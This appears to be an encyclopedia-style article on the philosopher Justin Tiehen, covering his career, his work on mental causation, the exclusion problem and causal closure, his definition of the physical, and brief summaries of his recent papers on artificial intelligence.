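# Justin Tiehen: Career and Published Work in Philosophy of Mind and Artificial Intelligence

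## Education, university post and areas of research

Justin Tiehen is a professor of philosophy at the University of Puget Sound in Tacoma, Washington. Tiehen works in the philosophy of mind and in metaphysics, the study of what exists and how one kind of thing depends on another. Many of Tiehen's papers are about the old problem of how thoughts and feelings can affect what a body does if the world is entirely physical. Since the early 2020s, Tiehen has also written about artificial intelligence, partly with Ariela Tubert, a department colleague.

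Tiehen earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Chicago in 2000 and a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, according to the University of Puget Sound's staff profile, *Justin Tiehen*. Tiehen joined Puget Sound in 2007, according to the university's announcement of four endowed professorships starting in autumn 2022. By then a full professor, Tiehen jointly received one of the four, the three-year Dolliver Professorship, with Tubert for work on artificial intelligence and the humanities.

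The department's *Faculty* page at the University of Puget Sound lists Tiehen's special interests as mental causation, physicalism and the normativity of the mental. The last concerns how mental states are subject to standards. For example, a belief can be mistaken and a choice can be irrational, but a rock rolling downhill can be neither. Tiehen's courses for autumn 2025 were Introduction to Philosophy, Philosophy of Mind and Philosophy of Science.

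The staff profile is a poor guide to Tiehen's current research. It includes the 2025 timetable but still lists papers from 2011 and 2012 as recent and a third, "The Cost of Forfeiting Causal Inheritance", as forthcoming. It does not mention artificial intelligence.

### Publications by date

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their writings, has a much fuller list. The first entry, "Emergence and quantum mechanics" (2002), predates the doctorate by five years. It is about a proposal to explain emergence, the appearance of new properties in complex systems, through the way quantum systems can fuse into a whole that no longer has separable parts.

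The next entry, "Disproportional mental causation" (*Synthese*, 2011), is the first on mental causation. Two papers followed in 2012. "Psychophysical Reductionism without Type Identities" starts from the exclusion problem, which the next part of this section explains. "Ectoplasm Earth" is about what it means to be a physicalist about the mind in particular, rather than about everything.

Tiehen then reviewed David Chalmers's book *Constructing the World* in 2013 and published an objection to it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2014. He objects to Chalmers's claim that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from a compact stock of basic ones. A second 2014 paper criticizes Sydney Shoemaker's account of realization. "The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences" (2015) offers a functionalist theory of those absences that are causes and effects. PhilPeople lists "Grounding Causal Closure"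 under both 2015 and 2016. He then published a definition of the physical in 2016, a survey of work on physicalism for *Analysis* in 2018, and a long defence of nonreductive physicalism in *Mind* in 2019.

Tiehen's work covers a wider range of topics from 2022. His papers from that year include one on whether physics supports physicalism, one on the metaphysics of Bayesian cognitive science (the research programme that models the mind as a system for updating probabilities), and one on the value of thinking for oneself. A 2023 paper examines the slogan that perception is "controlled hallucination". "The absentminded professor" appeared in *Inquiry* in 2024.

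Most of Tiehen's latest entries on PhilPeople are about artificial intelligence. "Existentialist risk and value misalignment" was published online in 2024 and in a 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*, and PhilPeople dates two more papers on value alignment to 2025, one of them about romantic chatbots. In "The Problem of Simulated Evil" (2025), Tiehen argues that any reason to think we live in a computer simulation is also a reason to expect efforts to bring about the best possible future to fail. Two other papers are listed as forthcoming. One argues that large language models cannot perform speech acts, such as asserting or promising, because they lack a grasp of causes and so of other minds. The other, "Superintelligent Zombies", argues that beyond a certain threshold a more intelligent system is less likely to be conscious.

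### Pain and the exclusion problem

Nearly all of this work uses a small shared vocabulary, usually taught with the example of pain. Philosophers conventionally pair pain with the firing of C-fibers, a kind of nerve fiber. The neuroscience is crude, so C-fiber firing is best read as a stand-in for whatever actually happens in the brain.

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or is nothing over and above the physical. The type identity theory, a very direct form of physicalism, holds that pain is C-fiber firing, in the way that water is H₂O. The theory has trouble accounting for pain in creatures unlike us. The philosopher David Lewis imagined Martians who have no C-fibers but whose "D-tubes" inflate when they are injured, and who then wince and groan as we do. If such a Martian is in pain, pain cannot be the same thing as C-fiber firing.

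Functionalism is the view that a state's typical causes and effects make it a mental state. Tiehen's *The Absentminded Professor* (2024) uses a working definition of pain as, roughly, the property of having some other property whose instances are typically caused by tissue damage and in turn cause winces and groans. In humans that other property is C-fiber firing, in Martians it is D-tube inflation, and in some future machine it might be something in plastic or metal. The lower-level property that plays this role on a given occasion realizes pain.

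Tiehen's working definition of functionalism is the role-functionalist one, which identifies pain with the property of having some state or other that plays the role of pain. If a human and a Martian each stub a toe, they share this property, although different things realize it. Realizer-functionalism instead identifies pain with whatever plays the role, so human pain is C-fiber firing and Martian pain is D-tube inflation, and the human and the Martian have in common only that the same description fits both.

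Supervenience is a weaker idea than either. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, so if two people are physically identical, either both are in pain or neither is. There can still be a physical difference without a mental one, since the human and the Martian differ physically and are both in pain. A tight link between body and mind doesn't always amount to physicalism. Chalmers rejects physicalism, but he still thinks that a law of nature guarantees that anything with the right functional organization is conscious, and that the laws could have been different.

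Nonreductive physicalism is the view that pain depends on the physical and supervenes on it, but is not identical to C-fiber firing or any other physical property. The view is attractive because it allows that a Martian with no C-fibers could feel pain, and it does not posit souls. It also has a well-known difficulty, the exclusion problem.

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A wince is a physical event, so something physical, such as C-fiber firing, was enough to cause it. Nonreductive physicalists hold that the pain is distinct from the firing, but if the firing was enough, it is unclear what the pain contributed. The wince could have had two sufficient causes, like a death caused by two bullets striking the heart at the same instant, but it is hard to believe that this happens every time anyone winces. The pain therefore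 seems not to be a cause. The same reasoning applied to beliefs, desires and decisions leads to epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states never cause anything.

Jaegwon Kim pressed this argument in 1998, as Tiehen recounts in a footnote to *The IKEA Effect & the Production of Epistemic Goods* (2022), and took it as a reason to give up nonreductive physicalism. If pain is identical to C-fiber firing, there is only one cause, so there are no competing causes. A realizer-functionalist can say the same about human pain. A role-functionalist, who wants humans and Martians to share a single property of pain, must explain what that property causes. In the abstract of his 2012 paper on reductionism, as given on PhilPeople, Tiehen traces the problem to theses that all physicalists accept, including supervenience and closure, which is why it is so hard to dismiss.

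Bealer (2007) does not follow Kim. In *Mental Causation*, Bealer starts from even stronger assumptions, that every event, including every mental event, has a sufficient physical cause and that no reduction of the mental succeeds, and then tries to explain how mental events can still be causes. Tiehen's own answers are in the papers on causation.

### The IKEA effect and the Absentminded Professor

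If Kim's argument were sound and nonreductive physicalism true, the pain would never cause the wince. Jerry Fodor wrote in 1989 that if epiphenomenalism were true it would be "the end of the world". *The IKEA Effect & the Production of Epistemic Goods* is a paper in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, but its main argument depends on the possibility that our minds cause nothing. Tiehen asks whether we would then lose anything of value to us as knowers.

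The title comes from behavioral economics. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found in 2012 that people overvalue what they have made themselves. Their subjects valued their own origami frogs and cranes nearly as highly as an expert's, while other people thought the subjects' work little better than crumpled paper. The psychologist Tom Stafford later suggested that people may treat their beliefs the same way. Tiehen argues that a person can rationally prefer a set of beliefs with fewer truths in it, provided that more of those truths come from the person's own intellectual work. This is a claim about value and does not depend on Stafford's psychology.

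The first step borrows from Ernest Sosa, who holds that a true belief is more valuable when the believer's own skilled thinking produced it. Tiehen then compares two versions of the same person. One makes a few mistakes, such as believing that Idaho borders five states when it borders six. The other makes none of these mistakes but is epiphenomenal, meaning that the brain produces all of this person's beliefs and acts of thinking never produce any. Tiehen thinks it is clear that one should prefer to be the first. If so, truth is not all that matters, and giving up some true beliefs can be worthwhile.

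A physicalist may object that the epiphenomenal person is impossible. If every truth supervenes on the physical truths, then so do the truths about mental causation, and a physical duplicate of our world would have the same mental causation as ours. Tiehen grants that this may be so but replies that philosophers regularly work out the consequences of views they think could not be true.

In the second step, Tiehen moves from whether one's thinking contributes to how much it contributes. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks a stranger the way to the Sears Tower and gets a correct answer. The visitor now has a true belief, but most of the credit belongs to the stranger. Tiehen extends the case to someone who learns everything from an Einstein-like friend and, by stipulation, understands it just as well. Tiehen would rather be an ordinary person who knows less but worked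 out more of it alone.

This second choice is more open to dispute than the first. A lifetime of excellent teaching doesn't sound like a catastrophe the way losing all influence over one's own beliefs does, so a reader could reasonably choose the teaching. Tiehen needs only the modest claim that the opposite preference is permissible. Still, the argument relies on degrees of causal contribution, for which Tiehen admits to having no rigorous account, and it leaves open how much truth one may trade away.

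Another worry is that independent thinking is good only for the group. Allan Hazlett has argued that people who do not simply defer make their community more reliable and its decisions more legitimate. Tiehen replies with Charles Taliaferro's thought experiment about God and a confidant who knows every truth only because God passes it on. The confidant's deference does not make the pair less reliable, yet God seems the better knower.

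The paper closes with conspiracy theorists. Tiehen does not defend them, because their beliefs are mostly false and a false belief has none of the value in question. On this account, they overrate what they have built, much as the origami folders did, but their wish to build something for themselves is legitimate. Tiehen suggests giving that wish a better outlet than deference. Tiehen mentions an experiment in which people who could ask a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines ended up more favorable toward the vaccines than people who read a summary, but is careful not to rely on it much.

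*The Absentminded Professor* returns to the philosophy of mind and to pain. It starts from the premises that absences can be causes, as when a gardener's failure to water a plant kills it, and that functionalism is true. Tiehen then imagines replacing someone's C-fibers with a small chamber that sometimes holds Dr. Pepper. Tissue damage empties the chamber, and its emptiness causes wincing. The absence of Dr. Pepper now plays the pain role, so it realizes pain. Doing the same for every other mental state produces a person with a complete mental life and no brain, whom Tiehen calls the Absentminded Professor.

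Tiehen argues that the case raises two puzzles. Philosophers already find it hard to explain how neurons could give rise to consciousness, and it seems even harder to explain how consciousness could arise from nothing at all.

The other puzzle concerns physicalism directly. The absence of unicorns does not seem to be physical, since a world containing only a scrap of ectoplasm would also lack unicorns. Nothing physical seems to realize it either. On most accounts, a realizer must guarantee what it realizes, and the physical facts do not guarantee an absence of unicorns, because one could copy every physical thing in our world and then add a unicorn. Physicalists usually respond by adding a "that's-all" truth to their base, which states that nothing else exists. This is acceptable enough for unicorns, but much less so when the absence is of somebody's pain.

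Tiehen also argues that such minds probably exist. Ned Block objected that functionalism would make Bolivia's economy conscious if its parts happened to interact in the right pattern, and Chalmers answered that this would take an outrageous coincidence. But absences are far more plentiful than economies. The lack of an asteroid in one place at one moment causes the lack of an asteroid in another place at the next, and so on without end. Tiehen thinks some of these networks of absences inevitably match the pattern of a mind, so that there are conscious "space ghosts". This is the weakest part of the paper, because a functional role includes what a state would do in circumstances that never arise, and a chain of absences that falls into the right order by luck need not meet that condition. Tiehen does not estimate how many would.

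One response is to deny that absences cause anything. Tiehen replies that the brain appears to rely on them, since motor neurons work partly by preventing a protein from shielding certain sites in the muscle. If absences cannot play functional roles, ordinary people may not be conscious either. Computer hardware raises a similar difficulty. Two robots might behave identically even though only one encodes a zero as a lack of voltage, and it would be odd if that difference determined which of them was conscious. The remaining option is to reject functionalism, but Tiehen admits to "functionalist sympathies" and is reluctant to do so.

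The manuscript ends without a solution. But in the abstract of the published version on PhilPeople, Tiehen argues that the Absentminded Professor should be compatible with physicalism. If so, the usual understanding of physicalism has to change.

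## How mental states can cause physical events

In 1992 Stephen Yablo responded to the exclusion problem by proposing that C-fiber firing is enough to produce a wince but too specific to be its cause. Tiehen argued against this proposal in "Disproportional Mental Causation" (*Synthese*, 2011).

### Yablo's pigeon

Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, states the principle that causes should be proportional to their effects. A proportional cause has enough detail to bring about the effect and no more. Yablo's best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red things. Someone shows Sophie a scarlet patch, and Sophie pecks. The proportional cause of the peck is the patch's being red. It is misleading to say that the cause was its being scarlet, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson patch, or its being colored, because Sophie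 ignores green.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, gives the test Yablo uses. A cause c "screens off" a rival c* from an effect e if e would still have happened had c occurred without c*. Red screens off scarlet in this sense. Pain likewise screens off C-fiber firing, because the person would still have winced if something else had realized the pain. On Yablo's view, the pain is therefore the cause of the wince and the firing is not, so the wince does not have two competing causes.

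Tiehen first argues that this account has counterexamples, which he calls cases of disproportional mental causation. An example he uses for another purpose in a later paper shows how such a case can arise. Suppose two kinds of brain state, P1 and P2, can each realize pain, but only P2 keeps people awake. Someone with a P2 pain lies awake all night. Pain is too general to be the proportional cause, since a person with a P1 pain would have slept. If causes must be proportional, P2 caused the sleeplessness and the pain did not. But most people would say that the pain kept the person awake, and it is hard to see why they would be wrong.

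The objection also applies to every account on which mental states and their physical realizers compete to be the cause. If only one of them can be the cause, it will be the realizer whenever the effect depends on physical detail. McDonnell (2017) examines one such account, by Christian List and Peter Menzies, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*. On their account, one thing causes another only if, across the most similar situations, the effect is present when the cause is and absent when it is not. McDonnell's second pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet. When Alice pecks at a scarlet patch, the patch's being red is not a cause on this account, because Alice would have ignored a crimson one. Likewise, pain is not a cause of sleeplessness on this account if the sleeplessness depends on how the pain is physically realized.

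McDonnell also objects that requiring causes to be proportional to their effects would make many ordinary causal claims false. Socrates died from drinking hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him, so the requirement implies that drinking hemlock did not cause his death. McDonnell concludes that proportionality makes explanations better but is not a condition on being a cause. If so, it cannot exclude the firing of C-fibers from the causes of a wince.

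Finally, Tiehen points out that some nonreductive accounts don't treat pain and its realizer as competing causes. These accounts can accept that the pain kept the sleeper awake and that P2 did too, which Tiehen considers a significant advantage. Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) later developed such an account in *Contrastive mental causation*, on which a mental property and its realizer can both cause the same effect, each in contrast with a different alternative. But a theory that accepts both causes must still explain why this overdetermination is harmless. According to the survey, that is a different task from showing that mental events are causally relevant. Tiehen's 2011 argument is a good reason to avoid Yablo's solution, but it does not solve the exclusion problem by itself.

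### Causal inheritance

Kim's causal inheritance principle holds that a particular mental state, such as a pain, has exactly the same causal powers as the physical state that realizes it on that occasion. Bliss and Fernández (2008), in "Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties", defend the principle against the objection that it conflicts with Kim's own view of what mental properties are. Tiehen defended it in "The Cost of Forfeiting Causal Inheritance" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2013), but rejected it in "How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism" (2019).

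The 2019 paper explains what a physicalist risks by giving up the principle. A physicalist could say that pains have fewer powers than their realizers. Sydney Shoemaker takes this view and holds that pain has only the causal powers that all its realizers share. On this view, since P1 cannot keep anyone awake, no pain can, even one realized by P2. A physicalist could instead say that pains have more powers than their realizers. But then the realizer alone does not guarantee everything about the pain, and the pain begins to look like an addition to the physical world.

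Keeping the principle also creates a problem. Kim argues that if P1 pains have only the powers of P1, and P2 pains only those of P2, then pains have too little in common to be a natural kind, the sort of grouping that scientific laws are about. He compares pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. There are laws about each mineral but none about jade as such, so if pain is like jade, there is no general science of pain.

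Tiehen avoids the problem by choosing the second option and giving pains more powers. He first identifies each particular pain with a particular physical state, so that when a pain makes someone cry there is only one cause. These particulars are tropes, which are single instances of properties, such as the redness of one tomato. Pain in general is the class of all pain tropes. Some are P1 tropes and some are P2 tropes, so the class is not identical to either physical type.

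This seems to make things worse, because if my pain is my P1 state, it should not have powers that the P1 state lacks. Tiehen responds with David Lewis's counterpart theory, which treats claims about what a thing could have done as claims about similar things in other possible worlds. Which things count as similar depends on how we are thinking of the original thing. Considered as a pain, my P1 state resembles possible P2 pains, which do keep people awake, so my pain would keep me awake if P2 realized it. Considered as a P1 state, it does not resemble them closely enough, so the corresponding claim about the P1 state is false. Shoemaker had already argued that a plastic knife has a conditional power of this kind, since it could cut wood if it were made of steel.

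Tiehen considers the objection that this reasoning attributes powers too easily. Call anything that is either an alligator or an apple an "applegator". By the same reasoning, the applegator in a fruit bowl has the power to devour a human being, because it could do so if an alligator realized it. Tiehen replies that only natural kinds have causal powers, and that pain is a natural kind while applegators are not. He offers no analysis of what makes something a natural kind, and relies instead on the success of psychology. That is enough to show that Kim's argument does not force anyone to give up the view that pain is a natural kind, but it will not persuade someone who already doubted that view.

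### The causal argument and Tiehen's dilemma

The causal argument uses mental causation as evidence for physicalism. Tiehen (2015), in *Explaining Causal Closure*, calls it the most influential argument for physicalism today and, although a physicalist, argues that reductive physicalists should stop using it. The version he discusses comes from David Papineau, with small changes:

1. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
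2. All mental events have physical effects.
3. Not every physical effect of a mental cause has two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, mental events are identical with physical events.

The first premise is causal closure, in one of Kim's wordings, which omits the word "sufficient". The third premise is that not every case of mental causation involves two separate causes, so the mental cause must be identical to the physical cause.

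Tiehen asks what makes closure true. Reductive physicalists can easily answer that every cause is physical because every event is. Closure might also be a law of nature in its own right, so that even if nonphysical events existed, they could not affect the physical world. The dilemma is whether a reductive physicalist can accept both explanations.

If it is fine for one fact to have two independent explanations, each sufficient, then there seems to be nothing wrong with a wince having two sufficient causes, and there is no reason to accept the third premise. If having two sufficient explanations is objectionable, the reductive physicalist can keep only the first, and closure is true only because everything is physical. We would then need to know that physicalism is true before we could know that closure is, so the argument could not give us our reason for believing physicalism.

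The dilemma depends on the two kinds of doubling being alike. Tiehen thinks they are, because we could have no evidence for the extra item in either case. A nonphysical cause of a wince would leave no trace beyond those of the physical cause, whereas two bullets leave two wounds. Similarly, if every event is physical, every causal chain we examine will conform to closure whether or not closure is also a law.

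Tiehen illustrates the problem with baseball. The Kansas City Royals did not win the 2003 World Series, so every event with a cause has a cause other than the 2003 champion Royals. The actual champions had effects, and these effects were not all redundant. It follows that the Royals were not the champions. The premises are true and the reasoning is valid, but the argument is absurd, because we know the first premise only by knowing that the Royals did not win. If they had won, they would have caused many things. Tiehen says reductive physicalists should likewise hold that there are no nonphysical minds, but that if there were, they would have no trouble moving bodies.

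Defenders of the argument reply that science supports closure directly. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, point out that a long history of physiological research has found no irreducibly mental causes, and infer that there are probably none. Tiehen objects to generalizing from the observed cases. If we already think that slightly warmer pieces of copper would fail to conduct electricity, then testing pieces of copper doesn't support the claim that all copper conducts. Reductive physicalists think that nonphysical events would have violated closure, so they can't use observed physical causes to show that closure holds whether or not such events exist.

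If nonphysical minds moved bodies, we would expect to find physical effects with no physical cause, and we have found no clear example. Tiehen accepts this evidence and thinks physicalism best explains it, and that closure then follows from physicalism. Papineau holds that if consciousness were not physical, we would have to conclude that it causes nothing. For Tiehen, a successful argument for dualism would instead remove our reason to believe in closure, so we could still think that pain makes people wince.

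### Ney's reply

Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, takes Tiehen to show that the causal argument is at best circular. Tiehen's own claim is slightly weaker. He denies that the argument must beg the question and compares its defender to someone who uses a videotape of the Series to prove the first premise about the Royals. The tape is good evidence, but anyone who has watched it no longer needs the argument.

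Ney restates the dilemma in six steps and rejects the second, which says that anyone who accepts two explanations of closure must give up the premise against overdetermination. One of her reasons is that facts often have more than one explanation. For example, someone is a philosopher because Justin is, and also because Alyssa is, and nobody objects to this. Another reason is that the two explanations of closure may answer different questions, one about what closure consists in and the other about which laws produce it.

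Ney's preferred reason concerns the purpose of the third premise, which bans overdetermination. Suppose Billy's and Suzy's rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A complete explanation of the break must include both rocks. So if a nonphysical event helped to overdetermine a physical one, the complete explanation would include something nonphysical, and closure would be false. The ban therefore follows from closure itself, and it does not apply to explanations of closure because closure is not a physical event.

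This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it requires a stronger version of closure. On Ney's revised premise, every physical event with a cause has a *complete* physical causal explanation. The usual version requires only a sufficient physical cause, and Suzy's rock was sufficient. Showing that nothing else contributed to a wince takes more evidence than showing that the brain was enough to produce it. Ney acknowledges that the link between closure and the ban needs more work, and that questions remain about how science supports closure.

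The reply also does not fully answer the other half of the dilemma, because even if closure can have two explanations, a physicalist needs some reason to believe in the second one. Ney also doubts that "every event is physical" explains closure, since it entails closure but is not about causes. This suggestion would help more, because if physics alone explains closure, there are not two explanations to object to. But the fact that unicorns don't exist is not about causes either, and it does seem to explain why no event has a unicorn among its causes.

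### Does physics support closure?

On the question of evidence, Tiehen argues in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* (2022), which Ney cites, that the laws of physics do not entail closure. Many philosophers have thought that conservation of energy guarantees closure, because a nonphysical mind would have to add energy to the body to move it. Tiehen replies that some causes work by preventing interference. A fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane that would have stopped a bomber helps to destroy the bomber's target without firing at it. Similarly, in a world physically just like ours, a ghostly substance might be about to stop a billiard ball when a second ghostly substance prevents it from doing so. The ball would roll into the pocket without any physical law being broken, but the second substance would be one of the causes.

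One can resist this by holding that a cause must transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect. Kim held such a view, and Ney cites views of this kind as the usual motive for worrying about causal overdetermination. Tiehen prefers theories on which a cause makes a difference to its effect, partly because they are the leading way to make sense of mental causation. If he is right, the causal argument should not depend on rejecting difference-making theories.

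Tiehen is more cautious about the inductive case for closure. Following Bertrand Russell, some philosophers argue that fundamental physics contains no causation, since its basic laws work equally well in both directions of time and relate whole regions of space rather than single events. If so, fundamental physics provides no examples of physical events causing other physical events from which to generalize. The causal argument also cannot settle whether causation itself is physical, because it relies on the worry that nonphysical things would have no effects, which makes little sense when applied to causation. Physicalists would need another argument, perhaps that their view is simpler. Tiehen suspects that such an argument would work equally well for minds and make the causal argument unnecessary. Ney had earlier recognized the same tension but drawn the opposite conclusion, that we should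 keep causation in fundamental physics.

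## What makes a property physical

The argument over causal closure assumes that we can tell which events and properties are physical. An obvious way to tell is to consult physics. In *Physicalism*, Tiehen (2018) calls this approach the Theory View. It holds that something is physical if a theoretical term of physics refers to it. Mass, charge and angular momentum qualify.

Carl Hempel raised a dilemma for this approach. If "physics" means today's physics, physicalism is probably false, because today's physics is probably incomplete. If it means the finished physics of the future, nobody knows what physicalism claims, because we don't know what that physics will contain.

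Some philosophers, such as Andrew Melnyk, accept today's physics as the standard anyway. Others argue that the appeal to an ideal physics still has content, and Bas van Fraassen suggests that physicalism is a stance rather than a hypothesis. Another option is to count as physical whatever a complete account of ordinary objects, such as tables and rocks, would mention. Tiehen notes that this seems to leave out gravitational forces and quantum wave functions, though no physicalist objects to them.

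### The via negativa

The via negativa ("negative way") avoids Hempel's dilemma by defining the physical by what it is not. In the simplest version, something is physical if and only if it is not mental. This suits the mind-body problem because a physicalist would be troubled by the discovery of a soul but not by that of a strange new particle.

Tiehen's survey gives two reasons why the simplest form fails. First, a type identity theorist holds that pain is both mental and physical, which on this definition means that pain is both mental and not mental. The identity theory may be wrong, but it is not contradictory. Second, the definition is too broad. G. E. Moore held that moral properties such as goodness are not part of the natural world. Goodness, as he understood it, is not mental, so the definition wrongly counts it as physical.

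Jessica Wilson's "no fundamental mentality" constraint (2006) avoids the problem with identity theories. It allows a physical property to be mental as long as it is not fundamental, meaning that something more basic accounts for it. A physicalist can then say that pain is physical, but cannot accept any fundamental mental properties.

### Tiehen's definition

Tiehen (2016), in *Physicalism Requires Functionalism*, argues against Wilson's constraint and proposes a stricter definition. A property is physical just in case:

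1. it is not fundamentally mental, and
2. no fundamentally mental property could realize it.

C-fiber firing meets both conditions. It consists of events in nerve cells, such as charged atoms crossing a membrane, and nothing about these events is fundamentally mental. Tissue damage might put a soul in a state that makes a body wince, but that state would not be C-fiber firing.

Property dualists such as Chalmers think that the physical facts do not by themselves guarantee conscious experience. If the feeling of a stubbed toe is a basic property that the physical facts do not guarantee, it is fundamentally mental and therefore not physical.

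Pain, as role-functionalists understand it, is a less obvious case. It is not fundamentally mental, because anyone in pain is in pain by being in some other state, such as C-fiber firing. But that other state need not be physical. In a world with souls, a basic mental property could have the same causes and effects as C-fiber firing and so realize pain. Pain therefore fails the second condition and is not a physical property, even if something physical realizes every pain in our world.

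The role property also shows why Wilson's constraint is not enough to define the physical. If every property that isn't fundamentally mental were physical, the role-functionalist's pain would be physical. A disembodied soul in pain would have a physical property, since it would share the role property with us. Pain would also be physical no matter how many different things could realize it, so nonreductive physicalists would be wrong to deny that it is a physical property.

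The main idea of the 2016 paper is that physicalism requires functionalism, so a type identity theorist has to be a realizer-functionalist. One can reach this conclusion from the definition. An identity theorist thinks that pain is physical because it is C-fiber firing. Pain then cannot be fundamentally mental, so something else must make C-fiber firing a mental state, and functionalists say that its causes and effects do. The identity theorist cannot identify pain with the role property, because that property is not physical. The remaining option is that pain is whatever plays the role, which in humans is C-fiber firing.

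Some identity theorists would resist this conclusion. They think that pain is identical to C-fiber firing, and that no list of causes and effects captures what makes it painful. A functionalist may suspect that they believe in a fundamentally mental property and are only calling it neural. They can answer that a property made up of ions and membranes is not fundamentally mental. The conclusion follows only if a property that is not fundamentally mental can be mental only by playing a causal role, which is close to what functionalists and their critics already disagree about.

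### What we could work out from physics

Tiehen also uses the definition to argue about what physicalists must think we can know. Howell (2015), in *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, explains the two options. Most physicalists agree that the basic truths of physics, taken together, guarantee every other truth, including the truth that someone is in pain. A priori physicalists think that reasoning alone could reveal this guarantee, while a posteriori physicalists think it could not.

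A posteriori physicalism is attractive because it offers replies to two well-known arguments for dualism. Chalmers argues from the conceivability of zombies, beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. A posteriori physicalists reply that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Frank Jackson argued that someone could know every physical truth and still be unable to infer what an experience is like. A posteriori physicalists accept this as a point about knowledge but deny that it shows anything about what exists.

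Tiehen argues that physicalism requires a priori physicalism, using the 2016 definition and Kim's account of how one theory reduces to another. On Kim's account, we reduce pain by first defining it by its causal role and then finding the state that plays that role. If we can know the definition of pain by reflection, and P settles which state plays the role, then someone who knew P could work out who is in pain. But some functionalists think scientists have to discover the role of pain, much as they discovered the composition of water. These functionalists could agree that physicalism requires functionalism and still reject a priori physicalism.

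Tiehen is more cautious in the 2018 survey. He writes that even if a posteriori physicalism is untenable, showing this requires an argument, and the definition of physicalism should not rule it out. This is consistent with the 2016 paper, whose definition of the physical does not mention knowledge.

### Objections to the via negativa

Tiehen defends the 2016 definition partly by attacking the theory-based one. The two can give different results for panpsychism, the view that mentality is everywhere in nature. Suppose the basic particles have simple experiences that physicists cannot detect, and these make up human consciousness. If "electron" refers to whatever plays a certain role in physical theory, and an experience plays that role, then the experience may be physical on the theory-based definition. On Tiehen's definition it is not physical, because it is fundamentally mental. The survey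 leaves open which result is better, since some philosophers see panpsychism as a promising form of physicalism and others think physicalism should exclude anything so odd.

Panpsychism also raises a problem for the condition about possible realizers. Suppose mass is a role property, the property of having something that resists acceleration and attracts other masses. If an experience could play that role, Tiehen's definition would not count mass as physical. To avoid this, the definition seems to need "mass" to refer to whatever plays the role, just as a realizer-functionalist takes "pain" to refer to whatever plays the pain role.

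Moore's goodness remains a problem too. It is not mental, and it is hard to see how a mental property could realize it, so it seems to count as physical. A piece of ectoplasm with no mental life also seems to count as physical, although *The Absentminded Professor* treats a world of ectoplasm as entirely nonphysical. These results matter less if the question is only physicalism about the mental, because a definition that wrongly counts goodness as physical might still be good enough for a debate about pain. Tiehen (2012) says in *Ectoplasm Earth* that philosophers have neglected this narrower thesis.

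Another objection is that "mental" is no clearer than "physical". Dove and Elpidorou (2020) argue that the term faces a dilemma like Hempel's, because current accounts of the mental are probably inadequate or partly false and appealing to future accounts leaves too much open. We can recognize pains and beliefs without a theory of them, so the objection does not make the via negativa useless. But it is harder to recognize a *fundamentally* mental property without a theory, and Tiehen's definition uses that notion twice.

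Brown (2020) challenges the assumption that physicalism excludes fundamental mentality. According to priority monism, the whole cosmos is fundamental and its parts depend on it. Brown imagines a cosmos that consists of a single brain or computer. Some of its mental properties might then be fundamental, because they belong to the whole, yet everything in that world seems physical. A functionalist could reply that such a property is fundamental and mental but not fundamentally mental, since it is mental only because of its causal role. This reply is less convincing if the role consists of relations among the parts, because priority monism holds that the parts depend on the whole.

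Other critics focus on the use of the via negativa in the causal argument. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer claimed in 2001 that Hempel's dilemma is as serious for "non-mental" as for "physical", and Montero and Papineau replied in their 2005 defence. Bishop (2010), in *The Via Negativa*, objects that the inductive evidence for the non-mental version of the argument begs the question in favor of physicalism. Tiehen can largely agree, having made a related complaint about the evidence for closure. The 2016 paper uses the via negativa to define physicalism, and one can accept a definition of a view without accepting a particular argument for it.

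### Reduction without identity

Philosophers often take reducing pain to something physical to mean identifying it with a physical property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives an example in which C-fiber firing realizes Alexander's pains and q-fiber firing realizes Madeleine's, so pain is identical to neither, as with Lewis's Martians. If reduction requires identity between types, reductionism is false. Kim called the view that multiple realization refutes reductionism "virtually uncontested".

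The argument depends on the assumption that reduction requires identity. "Psychophysical Reductionism without Type Identities" (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, 2012) is named after the position one can reach by giving up this assumption. On such a view, the difference between Alexander and Madeleine shows that pain is not a single type of nerve firing, but it does not show that pain is irreducible.

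In Kim's kind of reduction, we first define pain by its role. We can then explain Alexander's pain by finding what plays that role in Alexander, and do the same separately for Madeleine. Neither explanation requires that pain in general be one physical property. In *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom credit functional reduction with accommodating multiple realization and offering reductive explanations, but argue that it does not reduce one theory to another. Explaining each person's pain separately may leave us without a physical explanation of the general laws of psychology.

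A reductionist who gives up the identity claim also loses Kim's simple answer to the exclusion problem and needs another.

Tiehen's 2019 defence of nonreductive physicalism also raises the question of what counts as a physical type. If pain is the class of all P1 and P2 tropes, it is the type "P1 or P2", which sounds physical. Tiehen replies that joining two physical types with "or" need not produce a physical type, just as "electron or neutrino" is not a fundamental type even though "electron" and "neutrino" are. The 2016 definition does not obviously support this reply. If P1 and P2 are brain states, no fundamentally mental property could realize "P1 or P2", so the type appears to be physical. Pain would not count as physical under that definition only if it could also have a nonphysical realizer, but then it would be a wider class than the P1 and P2 tropes.

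### Nothing over and above the physical

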